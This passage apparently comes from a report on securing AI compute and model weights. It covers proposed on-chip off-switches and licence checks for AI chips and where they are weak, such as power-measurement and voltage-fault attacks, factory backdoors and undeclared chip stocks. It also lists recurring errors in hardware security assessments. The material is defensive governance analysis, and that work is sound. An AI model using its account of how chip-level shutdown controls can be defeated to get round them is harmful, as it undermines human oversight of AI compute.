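Other researchers want to improve the chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a licence check in firmware may give a physical attacker a single point to break. Ansari describes a design that instead spreads up to 10,000 small checks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. The checks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but Ansari doubts that such small circuits have room for protection against power measurements and voltage faults.

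An agreement that starts next year can't rely on any of these designs. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough chips have them. Until then, the parties would depend mostly on inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies. Even afterwards, a backdoor from the factory or an undeclared stock of older chips could defeat the limits. The owner also takes a risk, because whoever renews the licences can shut down the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the other side see the licences but not refuse them.

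### Errors that recur

Assessors often spend too much on defenses against exotic attacks while administrator access stays loosely controlled. The sign is that a company budgets for shielding or memory sensors but can't say how many accounts can read the weights. That number is the first thing to ask for.

Another error is to apply a result to hardware that nobody tested, as in "GPUs are vulnerable to Rowhammer", which specifies no card, memory type or ECC setting. The same mistake can make a system look safer than it is. Ansari warns against assuming that a TEE's security in a data centre carries over to small devices, where systematic testing keeps finding design flaws. An assessment should list the hardware and software version each result came from, next to the version in use.

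When a vendor declares an attack out of scope, the customer has to deal with it. Some assessors read "out of scope" as "safe" and write entries such as "Physical attack: not applicable, excluded by the vendor" in their list of risks. A better entry would name the person who controls access to the server and say what happens if that person is the attacker.

The last error is to set the tier once and never revisit it. An assessment older than the newest feature or supplier is a sign of this error. Suppose the developer in the first example adds a tool in June that runs customers' code on the model's own servers. An assessment from March would still list customers as able only to send prompts, although they now have digital hardware access. Microsoft's rule for keys is that access ends unless fresh evidence supports it, and the same rule would work for assessments. The approval could lapse whenever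 the company adds a supplier, a reseller, a new type of GPU or a feature that runs code.
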